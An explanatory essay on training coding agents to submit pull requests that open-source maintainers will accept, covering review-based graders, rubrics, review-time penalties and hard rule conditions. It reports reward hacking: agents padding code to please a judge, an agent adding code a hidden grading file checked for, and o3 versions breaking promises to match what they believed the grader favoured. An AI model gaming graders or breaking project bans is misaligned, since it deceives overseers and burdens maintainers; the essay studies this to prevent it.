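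The guidelines don't mention training agents, but their distinctions can be applied to it. Learning from decisions that projects have already published resembles the permitted kind of study, as does submitting one carefully checked fix and later recording the outcome. Sending a project eight versions of a change to see which one it merges is an experiment on the reviewers, even if each version is a sincere contribution.

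### Learning from reviews, rubrics and volunteers

Past reviews can supply a training signal without new submissions. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes CoRAL, a model trained to read a code change and write a review comment. The researchers tried two rewards. One measures how close the comment's meaning is to what the human reviewer wrote. For the other, a second model edits the code according to the comment, and the reward depends on how closely the result matches the developers' own revision.

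The second reward discourages vague criticism. A comment that code is "unnecessarily complex" gives the editing model little guidance, while a suggestion to move a declaration out of a loop specifies the change. The researchers report that CoRAL did better than earlier systems on overlap with human comments and on usefulness as judged by GPT-4.

CoRAL writes comments and doesn't train a coding agent, but a similar model could grade one, lowering its score for each objection a reviewer would probably raise. The model would learn only from written objections, so it would learn nothing from the many rejections that came without an explanation. It also couldn't predict an unwritten preference like GitButler's.

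Rubrics, which are lists of criteria, let a grader assess qualities that tests miss. *The Verification Horizon* describes one for web pages, with an average of 26 items per task covering qualities such as function, layout and appearance. Across 671 tasks, language models using the rubric ranked eight coding models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual head-to-head comparisons. These graders may be good enough for ranking models, but training depends on comparing individual attempts.

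When the judge scored source code and fixed screenshots, the agents also learned to exploit it by writing longer and longer code. The Qwen researchers then built a judge that tests the finished page in a browser by clicking buttons and filling in forms, and code length stayed stable. Training a model on the best of four attempts, as scored by this judge, raised its result in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. A maintainer's wishes are harder to test by clicking than a web page is, but the problem with length applies to pull requests too. A grader that favours long, elaborate code would push agents away from the kind of changes projects tend to merge.

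Adding rules to the rubric doesn't always help. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the instructions for an agent that chose the best of up to four complete programs. By the fourth version, the agent picked the program with the highest test score 67.4% of the time. A fifth version, with longer lists of prohibited commands and procedures, lowered this to 59.6%. The agent also sometimes repaired the code it was supposed to assess, or made excuses for failing tests.

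Paid panels of maintainers avoid many of these problems. METR's reviewers had agreed to take part, received money for their time and judged patches for their own projects. But they reviewed only 296 patches, and a single pass of DeepSWE's training would need 36,000 judgements. Developers would do better to use a panel to check an automated grader. If maintainers kept rejecting patches that the grader scored highly, the developers would know the agent had learned to satisfy the grader and not the maintainers.

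Users of an agent can supply feedback as they work. The Qwen Team trained a model on replies from its own company's engineers, which raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems it solved from 54.2% to 59.8%. On the problems the model still failed, a language model rated its communication 26.5% better and found fewer pointless retries. The training data also recorded whether each complaint was fair. These engineers aren't outside maintainers, but at a company such as cal.com the person who asks for a change may also be the one who reviews it. Such a project could agree to share its feedback without involving anyone else.

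Comparisons within one repository address the problem of target choice. A simple version subtracts the project's earlier merge rate for agent requests:

adjusted reward = outcome − earlier merge rate

In a repository that merges 90% of agent requests, a merge earns 0.1 and a rejection costs 0.9. In one that merges 30%, a merge earns 0.7 and a rejection costs 0.3. An agent whose work does no better than average expects zero in both places:

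- Welcoming repository: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0
- Strict repository: 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0

The correction would also have to account for task type. Otherwise an agent could gain by sending routine housekeeping, which projects merge far more often than performance fixes.

A grader could also learn from pairs of merged and rejected changes in the same repository. Qi and colleagues tested a language model on such pairs, and it usually identified the merged fix. It did so even in 12 of the 16 pairs where the share of deleted lines pointed to the wrong fix, so it was probably responding to more than patch size or shape. Suitable pairs are scarce. Only 74 of the 502 repositories with closed performance fixes had both merged and rejected ones. The rejected fix in a pair might also be a duplicate, in which case the grader would learn to score good code poorly.

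### Putting a price on review time

None of these graders directly accounts for the effort of reviewing a change. A reward could subtract it:

score = (speedup − 1) − price per minute × review minutes

An agent that submits nothing scores zero, because the speedup is 1 and nobody spends time on a review.

In this example with invented numbers, two correct patches fix the same slow function. Patch A adds a new cache across several files, makes the program 3 times as fast and takes an hour to review. Patch B rewrites one loop, makes the program 2.2 times as fast and takes ten minutes to review. Suppose each minute of review lowers a patch's score by 0.02 points.

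| | Speedup | Gain | Review time | Review cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 60 minutes | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Patch B | 2.2 | 1.2 | 10 minutes | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Patch A scores 0.8 points higher than Patch B for speed but takes fifty minutes longer to review. If points are deducted for review time, Patch A keeps its lead until the deduction reaches 0.016 points a minute (0.8 ÷ 50), above which Patch B ranks higher.

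The same formula can show that a change isn't worth submitting. If a patch saves about 0.1% of a program's running time, as the rejected matplotlib optimisation might for a simple plot, its score would be about −0.1 even if the review took only five minutes.

It is hard to decide how heavily the formula should penalize review time. A project with 500 requests waiting should presumably set a higher penalty than a company that has just asked its own agent for a fix. Review time is also hard to measure. Cal.com's getSlots request was open for over an hour, but nobody knows how much of that time anyone spent reading it. Developers could pay a panel to record how long its reviews take and use the results to estimate review time for similar patches. An agent might then learn to write dense code that looks quick to review. The formula also omits the years of maintenance after the merge, which could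 easily outweigh the initial review.

### Learning to please the grader

A more accurate grader may still not be enough, because a model can learn to work out what the grader rewards. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. These had undergone reinforcement learning to improve their abilities, but no safety training.

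The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents to give them different beliefs. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If the model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader favors, the two copies should behave differently.

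| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. A similar trend appeared in ordinary coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little over training.

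In one example the researchers selected, a model added unrelated text-handling code because a hidden grading file checked for it. A maintainer would reject that code immediately. Similarly, an agent that believed its grader counted deleted lines might delete useful comments or tests.

The results have limits. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the models held false beliefs that the researchers had given them. OpenAI's released models also go through safety training, and o3 is now an old model. But Højmark and colleagues also found the problem in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. After training that taught it to cheat on tests, its average shift in behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

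Under every alternative described above, an agent trying to help the maintainers and an agent trying to score well will produce the same patches and earn the same reward as long as the grader's scores match the maintainers' judgments. Developers therefore need tests in which the scores and judgments differ. For example, they could give an agent a task where the grader appears to reward a patch that the project's rules forbid, and see whether the agent submits it.

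### Hard conditions or costs

A project's permission, rules and limits on submissions could enter the reward either as penalties that a good enough patch can outweigh, or as hard conditions that the agent must meet however good its patch is.

Suppose breaking a project's ban on agents costs one point in the scoring formula. A patch with a speedup of 3 and a ten-minute review would then score 2 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.8. Submitting nothing scores zero, so the agent would learn to break the ban whenever its patch was good enough. A hard condition removes that trade:

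- If the submission breaks a condition, the reward is −1, however good the patch is.
- If the agent submits nothing, the reward is 0.
- Otherwise, the reward is the gain minus the review cost.

A forbidden submission has to receive a negative reward. If it received zero, the same as no submission, the agent would have no reason to refrain from submitting.

Masud and colleagues follow the same logic when they advise counting other scores only after the code has passed its tests. Permission fits this approach even better than correctness does, because maintainers decide who may contribute to their project, and a benefit to the project's users doesn't entitle a stranger to overrule them. Some of the conditions are also easy for a program to check, such as how many requests are open and whether a label reserves a task for newcomers.

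There are good arguments on the other side. Many rules are unclear. Matplotlib's 2025 guide, for example, didn't mention agents working on their own. Most popular repositories have no policy on AI at all, and existing policies change often. An agent that takes the lack of a policy as a ban would avoid projects that would welcome its help, but taking it as permission would add to the flood of automated pull requests. Strict conditions can also block valuable work, as when Godot rejected de Icaza's fix even though he had disclosed using AI. And if every attempt at a training task breaks a condition, the agent learns nothing from comparing them.

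A hard condition in a formula is also only as firm as the check behind it. If a monitor catches one forbidden submission in five, the patch from the example would earn 1.8 four times out of five and −1 once:

0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.24

The agent would still learn to submit it.

On balance, rules that are clear and easy to check should be hard conditions, and the software that submits pull requests should enforce them instead of relying on the agent to follow them. GitHub's cap on open requests already works like this. Bans on agents, tasks reserved for people and required disclosures could work the same way. Matters of degree, such as the size of a change or how well it fits the design, should count toward the score. If a rule is unclear, the agent's operator should ask the maintainers.

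Developers can train this behaviour without bothering any maintainers. They can put an agent in a copy of a repository, include the project's real rules, and mix in tasks where the right answer is to submit nothing, such as a bug that someone has already fixed or one that never existed.

### Practices for agents

Agents and their operators can adopt better habits without waiting for new rewards. Some practices have better support than others. "Measured association" means that researchers found a link between the practice and merging but did not show that the practice caused it. "Interviews" means that developers told researchers they prefer the practice. "Stated policy" means that projects ask for the practice, whether or not anyone has measured its effect.

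| Practice | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's rules | Stated policy | Projects differ on AI-written code, comments and credit lines |
| Search for duplicates | Stated policy | DataFusion's contributor guide |
| Ask before preparing a change | Interviews | Developers told Wessel and colleagues that they wanted a choice |
| Limit open requests | Stated policy | Caps of three at DataFusion and seven at SciPy |
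| Prefer small changes that remove code | Measured association | Merged and rejected fixes compared by Qi and colleagues |
| Supply a test that fails on the old code | Stated policy, for evidence of testing in general | Linux kernel documentation and DataFusion's guide |
| Disclose the use of AI | Stated policy | Nearly half of the policies that Hora and colleagues examined |
| Accept refusal | Stated policy | Matplotlib's code of conduct |

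An agent should read the project's rules first because they affect everything else. Some projects forbid agents from posting comments, so the operator has to ask the agent's question there. The search for duplicates should cover open and closed pull requests, including any other attempts by the same operator.

Linux's guidelines for patches that come out of research are a good model for a pull request description. They ask senders to explain the problem, how someone could run into it on a real system, how they found it and with which tools, how they tested the change, and who else has reviewed it. The example in the guidelines states that the fix wasn't tested on a running system because the author had no suitable device. The guidelines also recommend that first-time contributors have someone check the patch privately before they post it. An agent's operator can do this, so that the person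 who wanted the change does the first review instead of the project's volunteers.

In the study by Qi and colleagues, the preference for small fixes was less consistent than the preference for fixes that delete code. Merged fixes changed a median of 90 lines and rejected ones 159, but when the researchers looked at each agent separately, they found this difference only for Copilot. Rather than delete code to improve a ratio, an agent should check whether the project already has a way to solve the problem, and change the existing code before adding a new cache or helper.

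A test that fails on the old code is worth including because a reviewer can run it on both versions to confirm the fix. The agent should do the same before submitting. For a performance fix, the test needs a realistic workload and a limit that the old code can't meet. Including a test won't necessarily get the pull request merged, since Qi and colleagues found no link between tests and acceptance.

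Disclosure may reduce the chance of a merge, but it is still warranted because many projects require it and maintainers need to know who has checked the code and who will answer their questions.

If a maintainer declines a change, the agent should close the request and accept the decision. It can ask one polite question if the reason is unclear and the project allows agents to comment. It shouldn't resubmit the same patch from another account or write about the maintainer. If the maintainer gave a reason, the operator can save it with the project's other rules so that nobody has to explain it to the next agent.
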